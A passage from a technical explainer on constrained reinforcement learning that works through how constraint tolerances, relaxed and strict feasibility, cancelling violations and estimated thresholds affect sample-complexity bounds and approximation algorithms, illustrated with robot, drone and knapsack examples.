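so π can earn at most λ*ε more than the optimal constrained policy π*. With several constraints, the limit is the sum of λ_i*ε_i. In the two-state example with a threshold of 0, λ* is 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 buys exactly 0.1. The gain stops at a tolerance of 0.6, where always moving becomes acceptable. For the can-collecting robot, whose multiplier is about 1.27, accepting 0.6 expected rescues instead of 0.5 raises the main total from 15.89 to 16.02.

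*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) uses the same bound for contextual bandits, which are problems where the choice in one round does not affect the next. For discounted totals with rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier bound on the multiplier gives a gain of at most ε/(ζ(1 − γ)), so whether a tolerance is small or large depends on its size relative to ζ.

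Suppose a one-step task has a bold action with a main reward of 1 and an auxiliary reward of −0.01, and a cautious action with a main reward of 0 and an auxiliary reward of 0.01. With a threshold of 0, the best policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5. A tolerance of only 0.01 equals ζ here, and it allows a policy that always takes the bold action. This doubles the reward and leaves the constraint with no effect.

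The bound on the gain relies on randomised policies and expected totals. If the agent in the two-state example must be deterministic, its best reward stays at 0.2 until the tolerance reaches 0.6, then jumps to 1. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that similar jumps occur under anytime constraints, which require the running cost to stay within a budget at every moment with probability 1.

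For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the only useful action earns 100 and costs 10.01. Under an anytime constraint, the agent cannot take the action and earns nothing. A tolerance of 0.01 lets it earn 100. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent can take the action with probability 0.999 and earn 99.9 on average, so the same tolerance adds only 0.1.

### Why the best relaxed policy uses the whole tolerance

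The best policy in the relaxed set usually lies exactly on the lowered threshold. Its total can exceed that threshold only if no policy, inside or outside the set, has a higher reward. If one did, mixing in a small share of it would increase the reward while keeping the total above the lowered threshold, so the original policy could not have been the best.

A primal-dual method arrives at the same place, because its multiplier keeps falling until the surplus has gone.

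If the staff allow 0.5 rescues and the engineer adds a tolerance of 0.1 to the problem, the solver will therefore aim for 0.6. The engineer may have meant the 0.1 as an allowance for occasional error, but the staff would get the same robot if they had set the limit at 0.6.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility as learning goals

*Relaxed feasibility*, despite its name, is something other than membership of the relaxed feasible set. Vaswani and colleagues define it as a goal for a learning algorithm. The algorithm has to return a policy π̂ with

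V_0(π̂) ≥ V_0(π*) − ε and V_1(π̂) ≥ θ_1 − ε,

where π* is the optimal policy of the original, unrelaxed problem. *Strict feasibility* keeps the first condition and replaces the second with V_1(π̂) ≥ θ_1. The two errors in relaxed feasibility need not be equal, as Vaswani and colleagues note, so a designer can accept a large loss of reward and only a tiny shortfall in safety.

The choice of π* as the benchmark matters. The table applies three goals to the two-state example with a threshold of 0 and ε = 0.1. The third goal compares the learner with the best policy in the relaxed set, and that policy earns 0.5.

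| Goal | Main reward at least | V_1 at least | Accepted values of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Strict feasibility | 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| Within 0.1 of the relaxed optimum | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Under relaxed feasibility, a cautious learner that returns p = 0.8 succeeds without violating the constraint. It fails under the third goal, where the only successful policy that meets the original threshold is exactly p = 0.75. In practice, a learner with any estimation error would have to violate the constraint to reach that goal.

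The benchmark exists only if the original problem has a feasible policy. With a threshold of 0.3, no policy is feasible, so there is no π*. If we follow Paternain and colleagues and set V_0(π*) to −∞ in this case, any reward is good enough, and with ε = 0.1 the learner can return the policy that always stays.

As an intermediate step, algorithms for relaxed feasibility solve a relaxed problem in a model that they estimate from samples. Vaswani and colleagues lower the threshold by 3ε/8 in that model. The estimate of a policy's auxiliary total may be off by another 3ε/8, and the solver may miss its target by ε/4, so the three amounts add up to ε. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) lowers each of several thresholds by the same 3ε/8.

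Since the best relaxed policy uses the whole tolerance, an algorithm of this kind often misses the original threshold by about 3ε/8, even when its estimates are perfect. The shortfall is partly deliberate, so better data will not remove it unless the user also reduces ε.

### The size of a shortfall and the chance that the guarantee fails

Vaswani and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches its goal with probability at least 1 − 4δ, for a small δ that the user chooses. The probability is over the random samples the algorithm learns from. An unlucky set of samples can make a dangerous action look safe, and the algorithm may then return a policy that misses the threshold by far more than ε. This δ is different from the share of bad episodes in a chance constraint, which is also commonly written δ.

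Suppose a drone is allowed to crash in at most 1% of flights, the tolerance is half a percentage point, and the guarantee fails with probability at most 5%. On average, at least 95 of 100 training runs then produce a policy that crashes in at most 1.5% of flights. The guarantee doesn't limit the crash rate in the other runs. Before training, it therefore implies only that the trained policy's first flight will crash with probability at most 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6.4%.

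Most of that figure comes from the chance that the guarantee fails. Strict feasibility would improve it only slightly, to about 6%, because the algorithm also reaches that goal with high probability rather than with certainty. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) includes "with high probability" in its definitions of both goals. Reducing δ takes few extra samples, since the number of samples in these bounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

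### Absolute and proportional tolerances

An absolute tolerance does not scale with the limit. Suppose a designer limits failures to 0.1% of episodes and accepts a tolerance of one percentage point. The relaxed set then includes policies that fail in 1.1% of episodes, eleven times the limit. With a limit of 20%, the same tolerance would raise the allowed failure rate only to 21%.

McMahan and Zhu also define a proportional tolerance. For a cost budget B, the absolute tolerance permits costs up to B + ε, while the proportional one permits costs up to B(1 + ε), or B(1 − ε) if B is negative. For thresholds, the proportional tolerance lowers θ_i by ε|θ_i|. A proportional tolerance of 10% raises the limit of 0.1% to 0.11%, which is probably closer to what the designer intended.

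A tolerance proportional to the threshold gives no leeway when the threshold is 0. If the designer forbids crashes, a 10% tolerance still allows none, and the learner must solve the exact problem. This may be right for an outright ban, but the tolerance then does nothing to make the problem easier.

The effect of a relative tolerance also depends on how the designer writes the signal. The robot's limit of 0.5 rescues is a threshold of −0.5 if the auxiliary reward is the negated cost, and 9.5 if it is 1 minus the cost. A tolerance of 10% therefore adds 0.05 rescues to the limit in the first version and 0.95 in the second. Since no policy needs as many as 1.45 rescues, the constraint no longer rules out any policy in the second version. Adding a constant to the signal does not change the effect of an absolute tolerance, but multiplying the signal by a constant does.

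### The same tolerance on different scales

Papers also differ in how they scale the totals. Vaswani and colleagues use discounted totals between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). When they compare their results with earlier ones by Bai and colleagues, they point out that the comparison is not direct because Bai and colleagues use totals between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | ε = 0.1 as a share of the range | Unscaled equivalent of ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale |
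|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

For the robot, where γ is 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 on the unscaled total allows 0.1 more rescues. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same tolerance allows one more rescue, which is more than any policy needs. Vaswani and colleagues' theorem covers every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), and at that limit every policy satisfies both conditions.

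Wei and colleagues use long-run averages, so their ε is measured per step. If the signal marks unsafe steps, a tolerance of 0.01 allows one extra unsafe step in every hundred. In a 1,000-step episode, that is ten unsafe steps beyond the 25 that the usual Safety Gym limit allows.

### Shortfalls that cancel

So far the tolerance has applied to one finished policy. When an agent learns by acting in the real world, the policies that it tries on the way matter too. Let π_k be the policy in episode k. A common measure of the total violation over T episodes is the signed sum

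Σ_k (θ_1 − V_1(π_k)).

An episode with room to spare contributes a negative number to this sum and so offsets a violation in another episode. If the shortfalls alternate between +ε and −ε, as in an example from Pandit and colleagues, the signed sum never exceeds ε, although half of the policies break the limit. The alternative is to add up only the positive parts,

Σ_k max(0, θ_1 − V_1(π_k)),

which comes to εT/2 in their example.

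The primal-dual method that cycled in the two-state example has a total violation of 0 by the first measure at the end of each cycle, because the positive and negative terms cancel. But the positive parts alone add up to 0.6 per four-round cycle, or 150 over 1,000 rounds.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that this kind of compensation is not safe in practice. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors can do irreversible harm that careful treatment of later patients does not make up for. The objection is weaker if the limit is something like a monthly energy budget, or if all the learning happens in a simulator, so nobody is exposed to the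 intermediate policies.

Liu and colleagues take the positive part after summing over the episodes, so in their measure, episodes that satisfy a constraint with slack can still offset episodes that violate it.

Guarantees are harder to prove when slack in some episodes can't cancel violations in others. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave what they describe as the first proof that a primal-dual algorithm can make the sum of the positive parts of the violations grow more slowly than the number of episodes, T. According to Zuo and colleagues, that sum grows at most like T^0.93, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore shrinks like T^−0.07, so halving the bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

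Other algorithms achieve √T, for which four times as many episodes are enough, but Zuo and colleagues note that these results do not show that the last policy converges. Their algorithm keeps the sum of positive parts almost constant by temporarily raising the thresholds, which makes it approach the best reward more slowly.

Pandit and colleagues compared their method with standard ones on a supervisor that chooses among ready-made controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building. Standard methods set the weight on the cost according to all past violations, so costs below the limit in earlier rounds can offset costs above it later. Their method recomputes the weight in each round from the current cost estimates alone. Its total violation, counting only amounts over the limit, was six to nine times lower than that of the standard methods, with similar or better performance on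 the main task.

Counting only positive parts stops one policy's slack from cancelling another's violation, but high and low outcomes can still cancel within a single policy, because each V_1(π_k) is an average over starting states and chance events. The erratic policy described earlier, which meets its limit of 25 only on average, therefore adds nothing to either sum.

### A mixture can pass when some of its members fail

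The algorithms of Vaswani and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues return mixture policies, and their guarantees cover only the average over the mixture. A mixture is in the relaxed set if all its members are, but it can also be in the set when some members are not. A short calculation shows how far outside the set those members can be.

Suppose that a share q of the members miss the threshold by s, and that the others exceed it by ζ, the largest margin possible. The mixture is in the relaxed set if qs − (1 − q)ζ ≤ ε, which means that

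q ≤ (ζ + ε)/(ζ + s).

In the two-state example, ζ is 0.2 and a policy that always moves misses the threshold by 0.6. With no tolerance, up to 25% of the members can be policies that always move, the same share as in the primal-dual cycle. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit rises to 37.5%.

A large Slater constant allows more bad members here, because the good ones have more surplus to offset them, even though it usually makes a problem easier. Anyone who plans to draw one policy and keep it should therefore test it separately against the threshold.

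### Thresholds estimated from data

A tolerance can also arise because the agent doesn't know the threshold exactly. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. In the paper's model, the agent sees a noisy sample of each threshold at every step and has to estimate the true thresholds, the rewards and the transition probabilities.

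Their estimate averages the samples from the most recent episodes, using a window that always covers a fixed fraction of the episodes so far. This lets it adapt to changes while the amount of data keeps growing. Around the estimate they put a confidence width

w = √(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ)/N), or H if that is smaller,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, m the number of constraints, S and A the numbers of states and actions, T the number of episodes, and N the number of relevant samples in the window. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true thresholds are within w of their estimates.

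Adding w to the estimate gives a pessimistic threshold, and subtracting it gives an optimistic one. Each has its own feasible set, and with the same probability the sets are nested:

pessimistic set ⊆ true feasible set ⊆ optimistic set.

The optimistic set is a feasible set relaxed by a tolerance that comes from the data. The optimistic threshold is w below the estimate, and the true threshold can be up to w above it, so the optimistic threshold can be as much as 2w too low.

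Suppose the true threshold in the two-state example is 0, the estimate is 0.05 and w is 0.1. The agent would then choose as follows.

| Threshold in use | Value | Best p | Main reward | True V_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.15 | 0.9375 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Estimated | 0.05 | 0.8125 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| True | 0 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Optimistic | −0.05 | 0.6875 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Unlike a tolerance that a designer picks, this one shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly. With one constraint, 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, it takes about 7,300 samples for a single state, action and step to bring w down to 1, on a scale where totals run from 0 to 10. Early in training w equals H, so the pessimistic threshold is at least as high as any total a policy can reach, and the pessimistic set is usually empty. Zuo and He's results for the pessimistic version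 assume that some policy exceeds the pessimistic thresholds, and it may take a lot of data before one does.

They prove that the total loss of reward and the total violation both grow no faster than about √T, which matches earlier results for known thresholds. Their analysis also indicates that the pessimistic version violates less but loses more reward than the optimistic version. However, they measure violation as a signed sum, so even the bound for the pessimistic version allows individual episodes to break the true limit if others make up for it.

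## Why learning and computation are easier with a tolerance

When a constraint rules out the policy with the highest reward, the optimal constrained policy usually lies exactly on the threshold. A program that learns the transition probabilities from samples can estimate each policy's auxiliary total only to within some error, so it cannot reliably distinguish this policy from a slightly more rewarding one just outside the limit. With a large enough tolerance, either policy is acceptable. Without a tolerance, the program has to choose a policy far enough inside the limit to allow for the error, which reduces its reward.

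Vaswani and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a bold option and a cautious one. The bold option has a main total of 100 and an auxiliary total 1 below the threshold, while the cautious option has a main total of 0 and an auxiliary total 1 above it. The best policy picks each option half the time, which gives a main total of 50 and meets the threshold exactly. The Slater constant ζ is 1.

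Now suppose the learner knows everything except the cautious option's auxiliary total, and its estimate of that total is off by 0.05. The table shows the policy it would compute for each of three thresholds. The margin is the policy's true auxiliary total minus the true threshold.

| Threshold the learner uses | Reward, estimate too low | Margin, estimate too low | Reward, estimate too high | Margin, estimate too high |
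|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.05 | 51.3 | −0.026 | 53.7 | −0.073 |
| Unchanged | 48.7 | 0.026 | 51.2 | −0.024 |
| Raised by 0.05 | 46.2 | 0.077 | 48.8 | 0.024 |

With the lowered threshold, the learner earns at least 50 in both cases and falls short by at most 0.073, so it achieves relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1. With the raised threshold, it never falls short but loses up to 3.8 in reward.

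To come within 0.1 of the best reward without any violation, the learner must know the cautious option's total to within about 0.0013. Under relaxed feasibility, it needs to know that total only to within about 0.069. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so allowing no violation takes about 2,700 times as many samples in this example.

### An algorithm that learns from a simulator

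Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner has a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. For every pair of state and action, draw N next states from the simulator. Estimate the probability of each next state by its share of the N draws.
2. Add a small random number, between 0 and ω, to the main reward of each pair.
3. Build an empirical CMDP from the estimated probabilities, the altered rewards and a shifted threshold. The threshold goes down for relaxed feasibility and up for strict feasibility.
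4. Run the primal-dual method on the empirical CMDP for T rounds. Any solver for ordinary MDPs can find the best policy in each round. Keep the multiplier between 0 and an upper limit U, and round it to the nearest point on a fine grid.
5. Return the mixture of the T policies.

All the sampling happens in the first step, and the rest is computation.

The random numbers and the grid are there for the proof. The usual bounds on estimation error apply to a policy chosen before seeing the data, but each policy here depends on the data. The random numbers break ties, so with high probability the best action in each state beats the others by a clear gap. A small change in the data then doesn't change the policy, which limits the policy to a finite list of candidates. The grid keeps the number of combined rewards finite, so the error bound can cover them all at once. The number of samples needed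 grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate policies and combined rewards.

### The two sample bounds

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility, and

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples for strict feasibility.

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, ζ is the Slater constant and ε is the permitted error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

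The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for ordinary MDPs, so adding a constraint with a tolerance makes learning essentially no harder. The best earlier bound for this type of algorithm had S² in place of S, where S is the number of states. With 1,000 states, the newer bound is about 1,000 times lower.

The strict bound is 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times the relaxed one. Since the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), this factor depends only on ζ as a fraction of that total.

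| Discount factor | Largest total | ζ | ζ as a share of the range | Strict bound ÷ relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 400 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 40,000 |

The last two rows use the can-collecting robot's discount factor, with limits of 0.5 and 0.05 rescues respectively. If the staff forbid rescues, ζ is 0 and the strict bound is infinite. The relaxed bound is the same in all these cases.

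The strict version of the algorithm requires the margin ζ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within 20% with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) further samples. Their method uses only the auxiliary reward to estimate the highest possible auxiliary total. It keeps halving the possible error until the estimated margin is at least nine times that error. If ζ is exactly 0, the estimated margin normally never reaches this threshold, and the procedure runs forever.

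### Where the bounds come from

The relaxed version lowers the threshold by 3ε/8, so the optimal constrained policy π* remains feasible in the empirical CMDP if its estimated auxiliary total is within 3ε/8 of the true value. The best feasible policy in the empirical CMDP then has an estimated reward at least as high as that of π*.

The returned mixture can still earn less than π* for four reasons, each of which costs at most ε/4:

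- the random numbers added to the rewards
- the solver's error
- the error in the estimated main total of π*
- the error in the estimated main total of the mixture

The estimation errors are at most about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³), ignoring logarithms. Setting this equal to ε gives N = 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) for each of the SA pairs, which is the relaxed bound. A cruder argument would give a fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of a third. In that argument, the next state's value can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so its estimated average can be off by about 1/((1 − γ)√N) at each step, and these errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The third power is enough because the next state's value cannot vary widely at every step.

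The Slater constant no longer appears because lowering the threshold creates a margin. Even if no policy exceeds the original threshold, some policy exceeds the lowered one by 3ε/8, and this limits the size of the multiplier.

For strict feasibility, the algorithm raises the threshold by a small Δ. The estimates have to be accurate to within about Δ, so that a policy that meets the raised threshold in the empirical CMDP also meets the original one in the true CMDP. But π* may miss the raised threshold, so the learner has to accept a lower reward. In the empirical CMDP, π* is certain to be feasible only if the threshold is Δ below the original, so the raised threshold may be 2Δ higher than π* can meet. Each unit increase in the threshold lowers the reward by at most the multiplier λ*, so the loss is at most 2Δλ*.

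The multiplier can reach about 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), so the proof sets Δ to εζ(1 − γ)/40 to keep the loss within ε. Estimating to within Δ takes about SA/((1 − γ)³Δ²) samples, and substituting for Δ gives the strict bound.

### No algorithm avoids the extra samples

Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound for strict feasibility up to logarithmic factors. When γ is close to 1 and both ε and the allowed failure probability are small, any algorithm that reliably achieves strict feasibility needs at least this many samples on some CMDPs.

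The proof constructs SA + 1 CMDPs that are almost identical. From a fixed starting state, the agent chooses one of S + 1 branches. At the end of a branch, it can go to a safe state or a working state. The safe state gives only auxiliary reward. The working state gives a main reward of 1 per step and some auxiliary reward until the agent leaves it. In one CMDP, the first branch gives the agent the best chance of staying in the working state. In each of the others, one action in one other branch gives a slightly better chance than the first branch does.

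That action raises the working state's auxiliary total by only about ε' = εζ(1 − γ). But the agent can then visit the safe state less often and spend more time earning main reward, which raises its main total by about ε'/(ζ(1 − γ)) = ε. An algorithm that overlooks the action therefore misses its target.

So the algorithm has to test all SA pairs. The chance of dropping out is about 1 − γ per step, and the special action changes it by about (1 − γ)²ε'. Telling two such probabilities apart takes about

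(1 − γ)/((1 − γ)²ε')² = 1/((1 − γ)³ε'²)

samples, which is the variance of one trial divided by the square of the difference. Multiplying by SA and substituting for ε' gives the lower bound. A learner with a tolerance does not have to find the special action, because it can earn the missing reward by falling slightly short of the threshold.

### Online learning, several constraints and larger models

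Later work finds a similar gap in other settings. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and its online row gives the number of episodes rather than samples.

| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one constraint | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
| Online, episodes of H steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) |
| Simulator, n constraints | nSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | n³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
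| Linear model with d features | d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²) |
| Long-run average reward | SA(B + L)/ε² | SA(B + L)/(ζ²ε²) |

With a simulator, the learner can try any action in any state. In online learning, it has to reach a state before it can try an action there, as a robot in a real building does. Liu and colleagues prove that the same bounds hold under this restriction, with the episode length H in place of 1/(1 − γ). Their algorithm treats actions with little data as more rewarding and less costly than they appear, so that the agent tries them. The algorithm updates its estimated transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at a given step has doubled.

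The best analyses of ordinary MDPs do not all carry over to CMDPs, because some rely on the optimal policy also being optimal from every later state, which is false for a CMDP. The lower bound for learning with a simulator carries over more easily to online learning, because a simulator can generate complete episodes. If an online algorithm beat it, a learner with a simulator could run that algorithm and beat the bound too.

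*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends the 2022 algorithm to n constraints. With ten constraints, the relaxed bound is 10 times as large as with one, and the strict bound is 1,000 times as large. The relaxed bound grows by a factor of n because it depends on the logarithm of the number of grid points, and using n multipliers raises that number to the nth power.

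That factor may not be necessary. For relaxed feasibility, an older bound by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of n but has S² in place of S, so it is better when there are many more constraints than states.

Listing every state in a table is impractical when there are millions of them. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes that the designer can describe each state-action pair by d numerical features, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The bounds then don't depend on the number of states, and the learner has to sample only about d well-chosen pairs. With a tolerance on the constraint, the bound on the number of samples is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the known minimum for unconstrained linear models.

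Their main theorem also shows how strict feasibility weakens the guarantee on reward. It applies to any solver for ordinary MDPs and any method of evaluating policies, as long as their errors are at most f. Under relaxed feasibility, the mixture loses at most 4f of reward and misses the threshold by at most 6f. Under strict feasibility, it meets the threshold but may lose up to 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)) of reward, provided that f is at most ζ/6. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 1, the strict bound on lost reward is 1,600f, which is 400 times the relaxed bound for the same solver and data.

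In Wei and colleagues' bounds for average reward, B is an upper limit on how long the system takes to settle into a set of recurring states, and L is an upper limit on how much the starting state can affect the total reward, compared with the long-run average. They replace the average-reward problem with a discounted one whose discount factor, γ, is extremely close to 1. For relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.01 and B + L = 20, for example, 1 − γ is about 0.00003.

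The bound for strict feasibility is 1/ζ² times the bound for relaxed feasibility. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ζ is already a fraction of the range, and the factor is again the inverse square of that fraction. The upper bounds rely on an assumption about how much the totals vary, and part of the matching lower bound applies only to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often.

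**Low-rank models.** The linear bounds assume that the right features are already known. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which such features exist but the agent has to learn them. Over K rounds of learning, the lost reward and the signed total violation of the policies returned by the algorithm both grow at most like Ad²√K/(1 − γ)², with totals scaled to at most 1. The average shortfall therefore shrinks like 1/√K.

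The paper's comparison includes methods that keep the total violation at zero for finite tables and known features, but its bounds for unknown features do not reach zero. These bounds assume that the true model belongs to a finite list of candidates. K does not count the steps the agent takes to reach each state it samples.

### What worst-case bounds mean in practice

These theorems describe the hardest problems within small or highly structured classes. Most agents in safe reinforcement learning use neural networks, which satisfy none of the theorems' assumptions. Zhou and colleagues ran a neural-network version of their algorithm on a Safety Gym task, but their theorems do not cover that version.

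The absolute numbers are of little practical use. For a problem the size of the can-collecting robot's, with two states, three actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof of Vaswani and colleagues give about 27 billion samples per state-action pair. By an ordinary standard-error calculation, about 1,200 trials of each kind of search would be enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, the expected rescues of a robot that always searches. Estimating its main total to the same accuracy and confidence would take about 29,000.

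The ratio between the two bounds can be misleading too. It is 400 for the robot, but this assumes the largest multiplier possible for the given ζ and γ, which is about 1/(ζ(1 − γ)) = 20 for rewards between 0 and 1. The robot's actual multiplier is about 1.27, even though its rewards cover a wider range. Raising its threshold by 0.1 lowers the main reward by only about 0.13, so strict feasibility should require only slightly better estimates than relaxed feasibility.

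The reason for the gap seems to apply much more widely than the specific numbers. The example with two options is simple, and any learner that must stay within a limit has to leave a margin for its own estimation error, whether it uses a table or a neural network. The multiplier measures how much reward the learner gives up per unit of margin. In practice, it is therefore probably a better guide than the worst-case ratio to how much difference strictness makes, and primal-dual methods already estimate it.

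### Solvers that stop before the optimum

A tolerance also helps when the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly. Linear programming can solve a small CMDP to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, but larger problems usually require iterative methods, which approach the solution without reaching it.

In the analysis of Vaswani and colleagues, the primal-dual method needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε_opt², where ε_opt is the error the user accepts in both the reward and the constraint. Reducing that error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds, and no finite number guarantees zero error. In the earlier two-state example, the average over the rounds meets the threshold exactly at the end of each four-round cycle. If the program stops after 1,001 rounds, the mixture misses the threshold by about 0.0006, which is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.001.

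The bound on computing time, however, is sometimes larger for relaxed feasibility than for strict feasibility. The number of rounds is about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) for relaxed and 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) for strict, so the relaxed figure is larger when ε is below (1 − γ)ζ². This happens because the relaxed version does not use ζ and must allow for a multiplier as large as about 1/(ε(1 − γ)). A user who knows that ζ is large could cap the multiplier at a smaller value and avoid most of these rounds.

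The sample bound also depends on the choice of solver. Vaswani and colleagues prove it only for their primal-dual method with exact solutions in each round. For an arbitrary CMDP solver, such as linear programming, they prove only a weaker relaxed bound, with S² in place of S.

### Constraints that are hard to satisfy exactly

Some constraints cause difficulties beyond slow convergence. Finding a feasible deterministic policy can be NP-hard, as shown by the Hamiltonian-cycle argument, and chance constraints and almost-sure limits are hard even with randomised policies. McMahan considers these constraints and their anytime versions, which apply to the running cost at every step.

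The table states them as limits on cost, with a budget B.

| Type | Limit on the whole episode | Anytime version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The total is at most B on average | At every step, the running total is at most B on average |
| Chance constraint | The total exceeds B with probability at most δ | At every step, the running total exceeds B with probability at most δ |
| Almost-sure limit | The total is at most B with probability 1 | At every step, the running total is at most B with probability 1 |

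The two versions differ only if some costs are negative. Refueling is a negative cost, so a car that refuels on the way could keep its total fuel use within the budget and still run out of fuel halfway. McMahan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, a limit on expected carbon dioxide emissions and a chance constraint on wear. The vehicle must also make consistent, deterministic decisions.

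The knapsack problem shows why exact solutions are hard to compute. The task is to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit, and it is NP-hard. It can be written as a CMDP in which the agent considers one item per step and takes it or leaves it. Taking an item gives its value as the main reward and its weight as the cost.

Suppose the weight limit is 10 and there are three items. One weighs 6 and is worth 66, and the other two weigh 5 and are worth 50 each. If only the expected weight must stay within the limit, the agent can always take the heavy item and add one of the lighter items with probability 0.8, for an average value of 106. If the weight must stay within the limit with probability 1, the best choice is the two lighter items, worth 100. Finding the best combination under this stricter requirement can take a very long time when there are many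 items.

### McMahan's approximation algorithm

McMahan's 2025 algorithm finds a policy that exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget. In the knapsack example with ε = 1, it could return the heavy item and one lighter item, which together weigh 11 and are worth 116. Unlike the learning algorithms above, it assumes a known model, so it has no sampling error to allow for.

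It works by turning a limit on the whole episode into a limit on each decision:

1. Add a remaining budget to the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget to every state that might come next.
2. Allow only choices in which the immediate cost plus the average of the next budgets is within the current budget. For an almost-sure limit, use the largest of the next budgets instead of the average.
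3. Work backwards from the last step to find the best choice for every state and budget, as in an ordinary MDP.

For example, suppose a drone's remaining budget for the probability of a crash is 0.02, and the next stretch will be windy with probability 0.2 and calm with probability 0.8. The budget can become 0.06 if the weather is windy and 0.01 if it is calm, because 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.02. If the drone meets the new budget in both cases, it also meets the original one.

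The number of ways to divide the budget grows exponentially with the number of possible next states. Even if each next state has only two possible budgets, choosing the best division is as hard as a knapsack problem. McMahan therefore assigns the budgets one state at a time and keeps track only of the total so far.

There can still be far too many different totals, so the algorithm rounds them, and the budgets, up to multiples of a small unit ℓ. It then loosens each comparison enough that rounding never excludes a choice that was within the budget. For this reason the policy loses no reward. The rounding errors add up over the states and steps, and with H steps the choice

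ℓ = ε/(1 + (S + 1)H)

keeps their sum within ε.

If the algorithm reports that no policy is feasible, then no policy meets the original budget. If it returns a policy, the original budget may still be impossible to meet, because that policy may exceed it by up to ε. For a chance constraint, the tolerance applies to both the budget and the probability. With δ = 1% and ε = 0.01, the cost may exceed B + 0.01 in up to 2% of episodes.

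The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε, as long as the number of constraints is fixed and costs are not too large. It can also combine different types of constraint. McMahan describes it as the first polynomial-time method with any guarantee for chance constraints, and for deterministic policies with several limits on expected cost. If the states are continuous and the model changes smoothly between them, the algorithm can round the states as well, but then it may also lose up to ε of reward.

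A polynomial-time algorithm may still be impractical. With n constraints and costs between 0 and 1, the bound on the running time is proportional to H^(6n+1) S^(4n+2) A/ε^(3n). For 10 states, 10 steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 10^16 for one constraint and 2 × 10^29 for two. The second figure is close to the number of deterministic policies that depend on the state and the step, which is 2^100, or about 10^30. The algorithm is clearly faster than checking every policy only for larger problems, where the bound is already enormous.

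In a test on knapsack problems, the algorithm ran faster than the textbook approximation method and nearly always stayed within the weight limit. A version that learned the budgets with function approximation was faster still, but exceeded the limit more. McMahan expects that only this kind of version would be practical with very large numbers of states.

### Why the violation is unavoidable

The textbook knapsack method never exceeds the weight limit and gives up a little value instead. It can do this because taking nothing is always a feasible solution. For many of the constraints above, finding any feasible policy is NP-hard, so giving up reward does not help. Unless P = NP, which would mean that NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions, every polynomial-time method that covers all these constraints must allow some violation. McMahan concludes that the best possible guarantee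 is no lost reward and a violation of at most ε.

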